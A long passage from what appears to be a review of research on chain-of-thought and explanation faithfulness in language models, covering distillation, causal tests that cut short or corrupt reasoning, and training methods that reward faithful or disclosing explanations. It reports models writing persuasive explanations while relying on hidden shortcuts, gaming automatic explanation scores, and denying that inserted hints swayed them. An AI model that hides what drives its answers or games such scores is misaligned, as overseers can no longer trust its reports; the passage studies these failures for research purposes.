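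Training on explanations helped four of the six models when there was little data, but with 50,000 items it helped none and made four worse. Within each family, the larger model generally did better. Ross and colleagues treat a difference as real if it exceeds one standard error, so some of the results are probably noise, but three of the models went from gains to losses.

The largest effect was in GPT-2 large with 1,000 items. Without explanations, it scored 36.1 points higher on easy items, where the shortcuts work, than on hard ones. Explanations narrowed this gap by 8.5 points. Accuracy on hard items rose by only 3.6 points, so accuracy on easy items must have fallen by about 5, as one would expect if the model relied less on shortcuts. But most of the gap remained, and there were only 76 easy items.

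Results also differed by type of shortcut. On HANS, a set of inference problems that tests for reliance on surface patterns in sentences, learning to explain lowered T5-base's score by 2.2 to 4.6 points with up to 50,000 training items. It raised GPT-2 large's score by 2.1 to 3.4 points at every amount of data. On the commonsense questions, only T5-base with 1,000 training items clearly improved on hard items, perhaps because those questions contain fewer shortcuts to unlearn.

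The content of the explanations also mattered. With 1,000 ECQA questions, training BART-large on reasons for the right choice raised its accuracy on hard items by 2.2 points, while training on reasons against the wrong choices lowered it by 3.7. Combining the two lowered it by 1.7. Ross and colleagues suggest that explanations help more when they stay close to the topic of the right answer. As a control, they gave BART-large e-SNLI explanations from other items, and a gain of 2.0 points became a loss of 2.5. The benefit therefore depends on the explanation fitting its item, not just on having more text to predict.

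Training on explanations can change how a model answers, but it doesn't reliably make the model rely more on the reasons it states. This is worrying because e-SNLI is a large dataset, and researchers often train on all of it. The resulting model may write convincing explanations while relying on shortcuts at least as much as a model that never explains itself. Ross and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness itself.

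Newer work on self-rationalizing models focuses more on how well they explain unfamiliar material. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) fine-tuned T5-Large and the open model OLMo-7B, then tested them on 19 datasets they hadn't trained on, covering inference, fact-checking and spotting unsupported claims in summaries. A few explained examples were enough to adapt the models, much as 100 explanations were enough for WT5. Models that labeled more items correctly also tended to write better explanations, as rated by the Acceptability score.

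This score comes from another model, an 11-billion-parameter T5. The study recommends the score because it agreed with human judgments better than three alternatives did, so it measures plausibility. The link between accuracy and good explanations may mean that better models answer for better reasons, but it would also appear if they just had more correct labels to justify, because a correct label is easier to explain convincingly than a wrong one.

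### From crowd workers to model-written reasoning

As language models grew, researchers began to fine-tune them on longer explanations. GSM8K, a 2021 dataset of grade-school math problems, includes step-by-step solutions that people wrote. Such solutions are slow to collect, so it soon became common to have a large model write the reasoning and train a smaller one to reproduce it. This is a form of distillation, with the large model as the teacher and the smaller one as the student.

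*TraceForge* (2026) traces the development of this method. Distilling Step-by-Step used a teacher model's explanations as an extra training target for small models built for one task. Orca learned from longer explanations by larger models, and DeepSeek trained smaller models on selected reasoning from its R1 model. All three use the same kind of loss. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) observes that fine-tuning objectives rarely require the copied reasoning to be correct or interpretable.

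The argument about the training target still holds when a model writes the explanations. The teacher finishes the text before the student's training begins, so the text can't depend on how the student computes its answers. Even if the text faithfully described the teacher's reasoning, the student could learn to write it while answering in some other way. A teacher and a student that learned from similar data may reason alike, perhaps more so than a student and a crowd worker, but the loss doesn't measure whether they do.

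Often the text isn't the teacher's reasoning either. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) gave the teacher each question with its correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there. The CoS-E crowd workers had almost exactly the same task, since they also had to justify an answer they hadn't chosen.

The distance is greater still when a developer hides the teacher's reasoning, as many companies now do. TraceForge keeps a strong teacher's answer and generates new reasoning for it in a style natural to the student's model family. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct the hidden reasoning from the question and the visible response. A student trained this way imitates one model's guess about how another model reasoned. The paper warns that a more accurate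 student doesn't prove that the reconstruction recovered the original reasoning.

### When the reasoning is long and comes first

In WT5, the model has to predict the label from the input alone. If the target instead starts with the reasoning $r^*$ and ends with the answer $a^*$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(r^* \mid x) \; - \; \log p_\theta(a^* \mid x, r^*)$$

The answer term now depends on the written reasoning, so training can reward the model for using it.

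In one word problem, a boy has 5 cards, his brother has 3 fewer, and the question is how many they have together. The worked solution is "5 − 3 = 2, and 5 + 2 = 7", followed by the answer 7. A student model can lower the answer term of the loss either by copying the 7 from the end of the solution or by working it out from the question. The loss is the same if the student is equally confident either way. But a model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. If a problem takes twenty steps, the student may be unable to find the answer from the question alone, and would then have to use the steps already written in the solution to lower the loss.

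Long reasoning can therefore create pressure toward causal faithfulness, which short e-SNLI explanations written after the label can't do. It does much less for explanatory faithfulness. Suppose the student subtracts whenever a problem contains the word "fewer". On the card problem, it writes the right solution, and its answer depends entirely on the written steps. But if the boy's 5 cards were 3 fewer than his brother's, the brother would have 8, and the student would still write "5 − 3 = 2". Its solution to the first problem doesn't show that it was reacting to a word. Training penalizes this habit only as often as problems of the second kind occur, just as it penalizes reacting to "sleeping" only when the man is asleep.

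In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) tracked small models during this kind of training. They trained each model from scratch on invented facts and on questions that combine several of them. For example, when asked which of Alice, Bob and Chloe is tallest, the model had to write the three heights and then the name. The test questions used people who had not appeared in such comparisons during training.

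Partway through training on comparing and sorting, the models often gave the right answer after wrong or missing steps, so they had found a way to answer that didn't depend on writing the correct steps. With further training, the steps and answers came to agree. The mismatch was larger and lasted longer on harder versions of the tasks, so a model whose training stops early may keep it.

Even when a model's written steps agree with its answer, the answer may not come from those steps. Pengmei and colleagues found clearer evidence that answers depend on the steps in a task that requires looking up facts in sequence, such as finding a person's employer and then the employer's city. Models trained only to answer got none of the new questions right, while models that wrote the intermediate facts first got all of them. When the researchers traced which internal states affected the answer, they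 found a clear chain on this task but no clear chain on comparing or sorting tasks.

### Reasoning before or after the answer

If a student benefits from reasoning because it learns to reason before it answers, putting the reasoning after the answer in the training text should remove the benefit. Wadhwa and colleagues tried both orders with three small students, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the teacher. These are the results on CommonsenseQA:

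| Student | Answer only | Reasoning, then answer | Answer, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 63.11% | 67.20% | 70.92% |
| Phi-1.5 | 67.77% | 70.83% | 72.56% |
| Gemma-2B | 68.53% | 70.61% | 72.64% |

Training on reasoning helped whether the reasoning came before or after the answer, but it helped more when it came after. The same was true for every student model on two other datasets. A student trained to answer first has already answered when it starts to explain, so it can't be using its written reasoning to find the answer.

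The reasoning changed how these students answer by changing their parameters during training. Wadhwa and colleagues found that a few words linking the question to the answer helped as much as the full text. When the reasoning came after the answer, scrambling its word order barely changed accuracy. The students seem to have learned which words and ideas go with which answers, rather than how to follow an argument. The researchers also found that the GPT-2 version trained with the reasoning last became confident in its answer at earlier layers than the other two versions.

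These results measure accuracy, and a student model could become more accurate by learning better reasons for its answers. For example, if a teacher's text connects bodybuilders with strength and strength with throwing a ball, the student may use that connection to answer a question about pitchers. Its explanation would then be a partly true account of how it reached the answer.

The results probably differ from those on the lookup task because the questions differ. A model with the right associations can answer most CommonsenseQA questions in one step, but it can't easily find a fact that depends on another fact it hasn't yet retrieved. The order of the training text matters for causal faithfulness on both tasks, but the model needs the text only for the lookup questions.

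### Cutting short, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual tests of whether an answer depends on the reasoning before it. In each test, the model answers again after the reasoning has been changed.

- Cutting short: the researchers remove everything after a certain sentence. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the rest.
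- Inserting a mistake: another model rewrites one sentence so that it contains an error, and the original model continues from there. If the answer stays the same, the model was probably ignoring what it had written.
- Paraphrasing: another model rewords the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model continues. If accuracy drops, the exact wording may have carried information that a reader wouldn't notice.
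- Filler: the researchers replace the reasoning with rows of dots. If accuracy stays as high as with the reasoning, the model needed only the extra computation and not the content.

In one problem, changing the model's written reasoning changed its answer. In that problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67%.

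Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic had trained on human feedback. Reasoning changed its answer on more than 60% of algebra problems, but on less than 10% of questions in three school science sets. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, and putting filler text in its place didn't raise accuracy. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the large model's, probably because the large model could already answer without reasoning.

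These tests cover only causal faithfulness, and the student that subtracts whenever the word "fewer" appears would pass them all. Failing them does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful, since a model can reach the same answer by two routes and describe one of them correctly.

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied three of the tests, all but the one that inserts mistakes, to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B before and after fine-tuning. They report that fine-tuning made reasoning less faithful on average. The effect was small in the two GPT models and larger in Llama, especially after training on medical licensing questions (MedQA) or questions about everyday situations (CosmosQA). After this training, Llama more often gave the same answer when the researchers cut its reasoning short or replaced part of it with filler.

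This is weak evidence against training on explanations, because the training targets for MedQA, CosmosQA and a further medical dataset contained only answers. Lobo and colleagues added worked solutions only to the GSM8K targets, because training on answers alone hadn't improved accuracy there. Training a model to answer without reasoning could well make it depend less on its reasoning.

One example shows that fine-tuning can make the reasoning much worse. A man who wears contact lenses has a painful eye and blurry vision, and the model has to choose between five diagnoses. Before fine-tuning, Llama considered his age, job, lenses and asthma, although it also described a photograph it had never seen. Afterwards, it repeatedly wrote that the pain or blurry vision "is a serious condition that needs to be addressed immediately". That statement can't help a model choose between the diagnoses,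 so its answer must be based on something other than the reasoning it wrote.

Lobo and colleagues found that the Llama models trained on MedQA and CosmosQA were less faithful than the one trained on GSM8K, which includes worked solutions. This is weak evidence for including reasoning in the targets, because the datasets also differ in subject and difficulty, and those differences may explain the result.

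### Models before and after training

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, come closer to testing the effect of long, model-written reasoning. They compared two models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base: Qwen's own instruction-tuned version and one trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They replaced each model's reasoning with random reasoning, which should change the answer if the model uses what it writes. They also added a hint, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, which should not change the model's answer.

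The model trained on R1's reasoning was more accurate than the instruction-tuned model, at 84% against 76%. But each model showed the ideal pattern, in which the reasoning affects the answer and the hint doesn't, on three of six datasets, and the effects were similar in size. Fu and colleagues conclude that distillation improved performance without strengthening the connection between reasoning and answer. However, the instruction-tuned model had its own additional training, which may have included worked solutions. If so, the comparison shows only that R1's reasoning added little to the connection.

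They also compared a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model with a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, repeating a finding from *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024). The average effect of the reasoning on the answer fell from 39.9% to 32.4% of the largest possible effect. Most of the fall comes from a single logic dataset, where the effect went from 32% to zero. On grade-school math, it barely changed, from 98.2% to 97.1%. These results therefore don't show that this fine-tuning weakened the connection in general.

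*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) used a task for which the correct effect of every change is known. Four letters sit in four numbered boxes, and the model has to say where they end up after a series of swaps, writing the full arrangement after each one. Without writing the steps, the models that could do the task were no better than chance with four or more swaps. Xin replaced one arrangement in the model's own solution with a wrong one and let the model continue. For example, if the correct arrangement is A, B, C, D, the altered step is B, A, C, D, and the next swap exchanges the first and last boxes, a model that relies on its text will write D, A, C, B.

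Xin tested Qwen3 base models and their post-trained versions, which have completed all the training after pretraining. The table shows how often the model followed the altered step to the end, counting only problems where its own earlier steps had been correct.

| Qwen3 model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| 1.7B | 58.3% | 86.1% |
| 4B | 93.4% | 91.2% |
| 8B | 93.4% | 94.1% |
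| 14B | 97.3% | 99.6% |

Post-training made almost no difference to how much models with 4 billion or more parameters relied on their written steps. The 1.7B model did come to rely on its steps more, but post-training also raised its share of problems with correct steps from 53.3% to 93.4%, so it may have relied on them more because it could now carry them out. The larger models relied on their steps more than the smaller ones did, the opposite of what Lanham and colleagues found, most likely because none of these models could solve the problems without them.

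This suggests that on tasks that need written steps, a capable base model already uses them, and later training adds little. But post-training includes much more than supervised learning from explanations, so Xin's comparison can't isolate the effect of that learning. The base models had probably also seen many worked solutions in pretraining.

A model can depend on its reasoning steps even when those steps are bad. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined one student model before and after it learned from a teacher's medical reasoning. Its answers became more accurate, but its individual steps became less factually reliable. Some of the improvement therefore probably doesn't come from the steps, although these results don't measure faithfulness.

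There is far less evidence on whether such training makes models more likely to name what influenced them. *Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 on 20 MedQA questions. It used the concept-based measure from *Walk the Talk?*, on which a perfectly faithful model scores 1. The instruction-tuned versions scored higher, with 0.217 versus 0.084 for the 70B model and 0.286 versus 0.019 for the 8B model.

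With so few questions, the uncertainty is larger than the differences. The 90% interval is −0.01 to 0.585 for the tuned 8B model and −0.269 to 0.312 for its base version. McMillan and colleagues attribute the gain to training on human feedback, not to training on explanations. They also note that the tuned models may have scored higher just for following instructions, because the base models wrote long, confusing answers that the language model doing the scoring may have misjudged.

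*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that conclusions in this area may conflict because studies use different tests and models. The studies also train their models differently. A more direct experiment would fine-tune one base model twice on the same questions, once with bare answers and once with worked solutions, then test whether each version's answers depend on its reasoning and whether influences the reasoning doesn't mention affect them. Ross and colleagues used this design to study shortcuts, and Wadhwa and colleagues used it to study accuracy. The comparisons of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models all change something besides the use of worked solutions.

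## Can models be trained for faithfulness directly?

A human-written gold explanation stays the same however a model reaches its answer. To reward faithfulness, researchers need a training target that depends on the model's behavior, so they must measure that behavior before they can set the target.

The measurements may soon become outdated. When a single network produces both answers and explanations, training it to explain itself can also change how it answers, because both depend on the same parameters. Suppose a model uses the word "sleeping" as a shortcut at first but stops halfway through training. A target explanation that names "sleeping" was accurate at the start, but training on it now rewards a false report. Researchers can repeat the measurements during training, which takes more computation, or accept that some targets will become inaccurate.

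### Helping an observer

Hase and colleagues turned their simulatability test into a training game for two T5 models. The first model answers and explains. The second is an observer that tries to predict the first model's answer. The two train together, and the first model earns more when the observer succeeds. It could win easily by restating its answer, so the researchers subtract a penalty when the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone. If $p_\phi$ is the observer's probability for the model's answer $\hat{y}$, the reward for an explanation $\hat{e}$ of input $x$ is

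$$r = \alpha \, p_\phi(\hat{y} \mid x, \hat{e}) - (1-\alpha) \, p_\phi(\hat{y} \mid \hat{e})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between helping and leaking. Take the question about where John found his old water hose, with invented probabilities and $\alpha = 0.5$. The explanation "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses" might give the observer a probability of 0.98 with the question and 0.97 without it, for a reward of 0.005. "People keep old hoses near where they park" might give 0.90 and 0.40, for a reward of 0.25.

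This target does depend on the model, because $\hat{y}$ is the model's own answer even when that answer is wrong. But it is only one part of the training loss, and the model also kept learning from gold labels and human explanations.

The reward is hard to optimize because a model writes by choosing one word at a time, and a tiny change to its parameters usually changes no words. To get around this, Hase and colleagues tried treating the choice of word as a smooth function when computing gradients. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an explanation and training makes that explanation more probable the higher its reward. The table shows LAS, the leakage-adjusted gain in the observer's accuracy.

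| Dataset and design | Before the game | Smooth approximation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, explains without using its answer | −15.83 | −10.08 | −10.80 |
| SNLI, explains its answer | 4.34 | 3.03 | −0.61 |
| CommonsenseQA, explains without using its answer | −7.07 | −6.32 | −5.04 |
| CommonsenseQA, explains its answer | −1.31 | 3.08 | −9.15 |

With the smooth approximation, the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.58% to 75.21% for the model that explains its answers on CommonsenseQA. Only one of the four changes in LAS was statistically significant, a rise from −15.83 to −10.08. Even that rise is doubtful, because retraining the same design without any game, using other random seeds, had raised its score to about −5. Reinforcement learning was unstable, and Hase and colleagues advise caution about its results.

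Even a more successful game would not reward a model for naming a shortcut that the observer had already learned. The researchers also warn that two models trained together may come to use language differently from people, in which case the explanations would help the observer but not a human reader.

Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, also reward explanations that help a second model, but that model has to predict the gold answer. Their method, MARIO, starts with a T5 model of about 0.7 billion parameters that has learned to write explanations like GPT-3's and then answer. The model writes new explanations, and the researchers score them, sort them into bins by score, and train the model on them, tagging each explanation with its bin. At test time they give the model the best bin's tag.

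MARIO uses four scores. An 11-billion-parameter model rates whether the explanation makes sense, a formula penalizes repeated phrases, and the answer earns a point if it is correct. The fourth score, consistency, measures how much the explanation $e$ raises another model's probability of the gold answer $a^*$ to question $q$:

$$\text{consistency} = P(a^* \mid q, e) - P(a^* \mid q)$$

On five datasets, annotators compared explanations from MARIO and from ordinary fine-tuning, and preferred only MARIO's in 67% to 83% of cases. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, accuracy rose from 57.64% to 65.07%, but consistency rose much less, from −0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1.

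Cheah and colleagues object that this reward favors persuasive justifications and may discourage a model from disclosing its biases. Ramnath and colleagues state that their explanation scores do not depend on the model's answer. If the premise is "A man lies in bed, snoring" and the gold label is entailment, a model might be about to output "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping" in the hypothesis. An explanation that reported this would get a low consistency score. In MARIO the explanation comes first, so a better argument might lead the model to a better answer. But when the shortcut happens to give the right label, the reward favors an explanation that sounds human over one that truthfully reports the shortcut.

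Models can also learn to exploit automatic scores for explanations. Ramnath and colleagues rewarded their model for factual accuracy, as judged by a larger model. When asked whether a snow leopard can swim, their model wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice. After they added a reward for varied wording, the model began to leave explanations unfinished. For example, when asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, it only defined hypothermia.

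### Making the answer follow the reasoning

One can make the model follow its explanation instead of making the explanation describe the model. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system for this called FRODO, in which one model reads a question and writes reasoning, and a second model reads both and answers.

The training text comes from large language models, mostly GPT-3. For each question, Paul and colleagues collected correct reasoning $r_w$, which leads to the right answer $a_w$, and counterfactual reasoning $r_l$, which leads to a different answer $a_l$. They also collected irrelevant reasoning to use as bad examples for the first model.

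The first model learns through direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse texts. Let $f(r, x)$ measure how much more probable the text $r$ has become since the start of this stage. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(f(r_w, x) - f(r_l, x)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favor the correct reasoning over the alternative.

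The second model has a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} = -\log P(a_w \mid x, r_w) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}} = -\log P(a_l \mid x, r_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - [\,h(x, r_w, a_w) - h(x, r_l, a_w)\,]\bigr)$$

Here $h$ is the model's raw score for an answer. The ranking loss asks for the right answer to score at least one point higher after correct reasoning than after counterfactual reasoning. (The paper prints a plus sign in place of the minus, which would train the opposite of what it describes.)

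The counterfactual loss is the most interesting of these. It trains the model to give two different answers to the same question, depending on the reasoning, so the model can't lower both of the first two losses by answering from the question alone. Ordinary fine-tuning on written reasoning doesn't prevent this.

To test the result, Paul and colleagues gave the second model a question along with the reasoning for an altered version of that question. One question asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. The altered version asks about Neptune instead, and its reasoning explains that Poseidon and Neptune are both gods of the sea. A model that follows this reasoning should answer yes to the original question. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls when such reasoning replaces the correct reasoning. All the models are versions of T5 with 3 billion parameters, and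 QuaRel is a set of questions about how physical quantities affect one another.

| Training | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |
| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| FRODO without the ranking loss | 36.2 | 30.6 |

FRODO's answers depended more on the reasoning, and the increase was clear on StrategyQA. The counterfactual loss contributed the most to this increase. The smaller version was also 4.7 to 5.7 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on four datasets, so the greater dependence did not lower its accuracy.

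A larger fall isn't always better. When Paul and colleagues gave GPT-4 wrong steps for math problems, it often treated them as mistakes and wrote correct ones. That lowers its score on this test, although most users would want it to correct the mistakes. A model can also score well by copying its answer from the reasoning. The researchers noticed that reasoning for multiple-choice questions often contains the answer, and that ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to copy it. A model that copies the last few words will change its answer whenever those words change, and the counterfactual loss doesn't prevent this.

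Explanatory faithfulness is also a problem, as it is for pipelines, because the preferred reasoning doesn't depend on how the first model decides what to write. Paul and colleagues do report that FRODO's reasoning helps an observer predict its answers on StrategyQA more than the other methods' reasoning does. They call the measure LAS, but their formula doesn't adjust for leakage, so the gain could come from reasoning that contains the answer. They also acknowledge that their causal tests don't evaluate the model's internal reasoning.

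### Choosing a model's own most faithful reasoning

In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) had a model answer questions step by step, scored each piece of reasoning for faithfulness, and fine-tuned the model on its own highest-scoring reasoning.

Their score builds on the tests that cut reasoning short. They give the model none of its steps, then the first, then the first two, and so on, and record the probability of its final answer each time. The score is the area above the resulting curve. Suppose a model works out 5 factorial in two steps, and its probability for "120" is 0.10 at the start, 0.40 after one step and 1.00 after both. The score is 0.53. If the probabilities were 0.95, 0.97 and 1.00, the score would be 0.03. A high score means that the answer depended on the steps, so the score measures causal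 faithfulness.

The table shows accuracy and this score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning. AQuA contains algebra problems, LogiQA contains logic questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with a popular falsehood.

| Fine-tuning | AQuA | LogiQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43%, 0.61 | 38%, 0.41 | 56%, 0.23 |
| Gold answers only | 43%, 0.68 | 44%, 0.65 | 75%, 0.23 |
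| The model's most faithful reasoning | 43%, 0.63 | 45%, 0.44 | 55%, 0.31 |

Ley and colleagues write that fine-tuning can force faithful reasoning on TruthfulQA, but with accuracy about 20% lower. That matches the difference between the last two rows, 75% for training on gold data and 55% for training on the model's own reasoning. Training on its own reasoning hardly changed the model's accuracy from before fine-tuning, so the 20% is an improvement the model missed by not learning the right answers from gold data.

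The middle row is harder to explain. On LogiQA, training on bare answers raised the faithfulness score from 0.41 to 0.65, far more than training on faithful reasoning did. One possible reason is that the score depends on how confident the model is before it reads any steps. If fine-tuning made the model less confident at that point, the area above the curve would grow, even if the steps explained its decisions no better than before.

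Other results were mixed. GPT-3.5's score on LogiQA rose from 0.40 to 0.51 after it trained on its most faithful reasoning, but its AQuA score didn't improve. Ley and colleagues also tried putting faithful examples in the prompt and shifting the activity of parts of the network that seemed to track faithfulness. Neither method worked consistently. They conclude that current techniques may not be enough.

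Selection is also limited because it can only reinforce kinds of explanation that the model already writes. If a model never mentions its reaction to "sleeping", there will be no explanation that does to select.

### Building explanations from measured influence

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* gets round that limit by constructing the explanations. The researchers blank out each word of an input in turn and measure how much the probability of the model's answer falls. If $x_{-w}$ is the input without word $w$, the influence of that word is

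$$I(w) = p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x) - p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

The word with the greatest influence on the model's answer becomes the explanation. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, that word might be "hate". The explanation can take three styles. In the attribution style, the model names the word. In the redaction style, it rewrites the sentence with the word blanked out. In the counterfactual style, it replaces the word so that the answer should change, as in "I love waking up early".

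They trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2, an open chat model based on Llama 2. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of tweets, sorting news headlines by topic, and SNLI. An explanation passes if making the edit it implies changes the model's answer. Training raised the pass rate in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. On tweets, for example, the smaller model's rate in the attribution style rose from 12.0% to 30.0%, and the larger model's rate in the counterfactual style rose from 30.3% to 59.5%. When they trained on gold labels instead, the rate changed little or fell.

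The trained model's pass rate of 30% is close to that of the target explanations. On a sample of tweets, the words chosen for the smaller model passed only 34.2% of the time, because many answers stay the same whichever single word is blanked out. With only two labels, if blanking out some single word changes the answer, blanking out the most influential one should change it too. A one-word explanation could therefore hardly score higher on those tweets, so the trained model came close to the limit, and many of the explanations that fail may still identify the most influential word.

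The researchers tested how far the improvement spreads:

- When they allowed explanations of any length, models trained on single words in the attribution style still did better, with the smaller model going from 21.6% to 45.1%. Comparing explanations with the same number of words, only this style improved consistently.
- Training the larger model to name words in tweets raised its pass rate by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on news. The other two styles mostly didn't carry over to new tasks.
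- Training in one style often helped in the others. A model that had learned to name influential words in tweets also got better at blanking them out and at replacing them.

The last result is encouraging because the styles require such different outputs. The researchers also found that the same model lists words like "not" and "hate" for tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" for news, which they take as a sign that it hasn't learned a single fixed strategy. But a person would choose much the same words, so the model may have learned which words usually matter for a task, without any special information about which ones influenced its own predictions. Training it on the words that influenced a different model would help distinguish these possibilities, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

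The models also changed more than the paper acknowledges. Its figures show the larger model's accuracy falling from 81.5% to 59.7% on news, and from 81.4% to 65.3% on SNLI, after training in the attribution style, yet it reports no significant drop. A model that answers so differently may no longer depend on the same words, so the targets were probably out of date for many inputs. And if its answers became easier to change, its explanations would pass more often regardless of which word it named. On tweets, accuracy in this style rose by about seven points, so the results there are easier to trust.

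### Rewarding disclosure

Cheah and colleagues reward free-text explanations that name what changed the model's answer. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model must say whether Jordan did it to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose the model answers "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the researchers add that Jordan stayed late "secretly". A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly". An explanation that only describes Jordan's motives in general terms leaves out the word that changed the answer.

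Write $Y$ and $Y'$ for the answers before and after the insertion, and $Z'$ for the explanation of the second answer. Influence, mention and reward are each 1 or 0:

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbf{1}\{Y' \neq Y\} \qquad \mathcal{M} = \mathbf{1}\{\text{inserted text appears in } Z'\} \qquad r = \mathbf{1}\{\mathcal{M} = \mathcal{I}\}$$

The model gets the reward for mentioning inserted text that changed its answer or for leaving out inserted text that didn't. The researchers balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer. A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, therefore gets the reward only half the time.

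They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on e-SNLI and Social-IQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 explanations, and training made those with above-average rewards more probable. The insertions were either a random word or an opinion in favor of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is" followed by a letter.

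The paper's text reports the same Phi-CCT scores, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen, for two different experiments on inserted opinions. Its tables list both scores under reinforcement learning. Phi-CCT is the correlation between influence and mention, measured here on two datasets not used in training, ComVE and StrategyQA.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
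|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.210 | 0.404 |
| Random words | Random words, new datasets | −0.073 | 0.070 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.058 | 0.607 |
| Opinions | Opinions, new datasets | 0.012 | 0.246 | 0.048 | 0.691 |
| Random words | Opinions | 0.038 | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.069 |
| Opinions | Random words | 0.048 | 0.178 | 0.210 | 0.208 |

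The gains are large on familiar datasets with the same kind of insertion. With random words, very little of the gain carried over to new datasets. Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weak or absent. The best case in the table is 0.178, in the last row, for Llama trained on opinions and tested on random words. The paper's text reverses this, stating that Llama trained on random words and improved on opinions, and then argues that random words force the model to learn a general rule about disclosure. If the table is right, the result does not support that argument.

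A simple rule might explain why Qwen's disclosure of opinions carried over so well to new datasets. The inserted opinion always favors a wrong answer. If the model gives that answer, the opinion probably changed its response, and if it gives another answer, the opinion probably didn't. A model could therefore do well by mentioning the teacher whenever its answer matches the teacher's, and this rule works on any dataset with the same kind of phrase. No such rule exists for random words. A supervisor might still find the disclosures of opinions useful, but the model could produce them without any access to what caused its answer.

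Balanced data also make the explanations look more faithful than they are. If a model's errors split evenly between opinions that change its answer and opinions that don't, a correlation of 0.664 means that its explanations are correct in about 83% of cases. If only 5% of the opinions it was given in use changed its answer, it would mention about 83% of those and 17% of the rest. Only about one in five of its mentions would then be of an opinion that changed its answer.

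### Detection and supervised training

Cheah and colleagues also ran a supervised experiment in which they showed the models an original prompt and its altered version, and trained them to answer yes or no to whether the insertion changed their own answer. Qwen learned this fairly well. On data not used in training, the correlation between its predictions and the true labels rose from 0.239 to 0.552 for random words and from −0.049 to 0.592 for opinions. The figures for Llama are less reliable because they are identical for training and test data and show Llama doing far better on the kind of insertion it hadn't trained on. Someone may have swapped two rows.

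When asked to explain their answers, these models still didn't mention the insertions, and sometimes denied that a word had any effect. The paper concludes that supervised training teaches models to detect insertions but not to disclose them, while reinforcement learning teaches both, but it gives no scores for this part of the comparison. More importantly, the supervised models were trained only to output a single word, never to explain, so it isn't surprising that their explanations stayed much the same. The result therefore doesn't show that supervised learning is the obstacle. A fairer test would fine-tune a model on explanations that earn the reward and compare it with reinforcement learning on the same prompts.

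The influence labels can also become outdated, because Cheah and colleagues computed them only once, from the model before training. The researchers acknowledge this and add that part of the gain may come from the model's answers drifting toward the old labels. They describe updating the labels during training as the natural next step. The paper also describes its evaluation inconsistently, as a comparison of the explanations with the trained model's current answers in one passage and with the original model's answers in another.

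### Mentioning a word without admitting its influence

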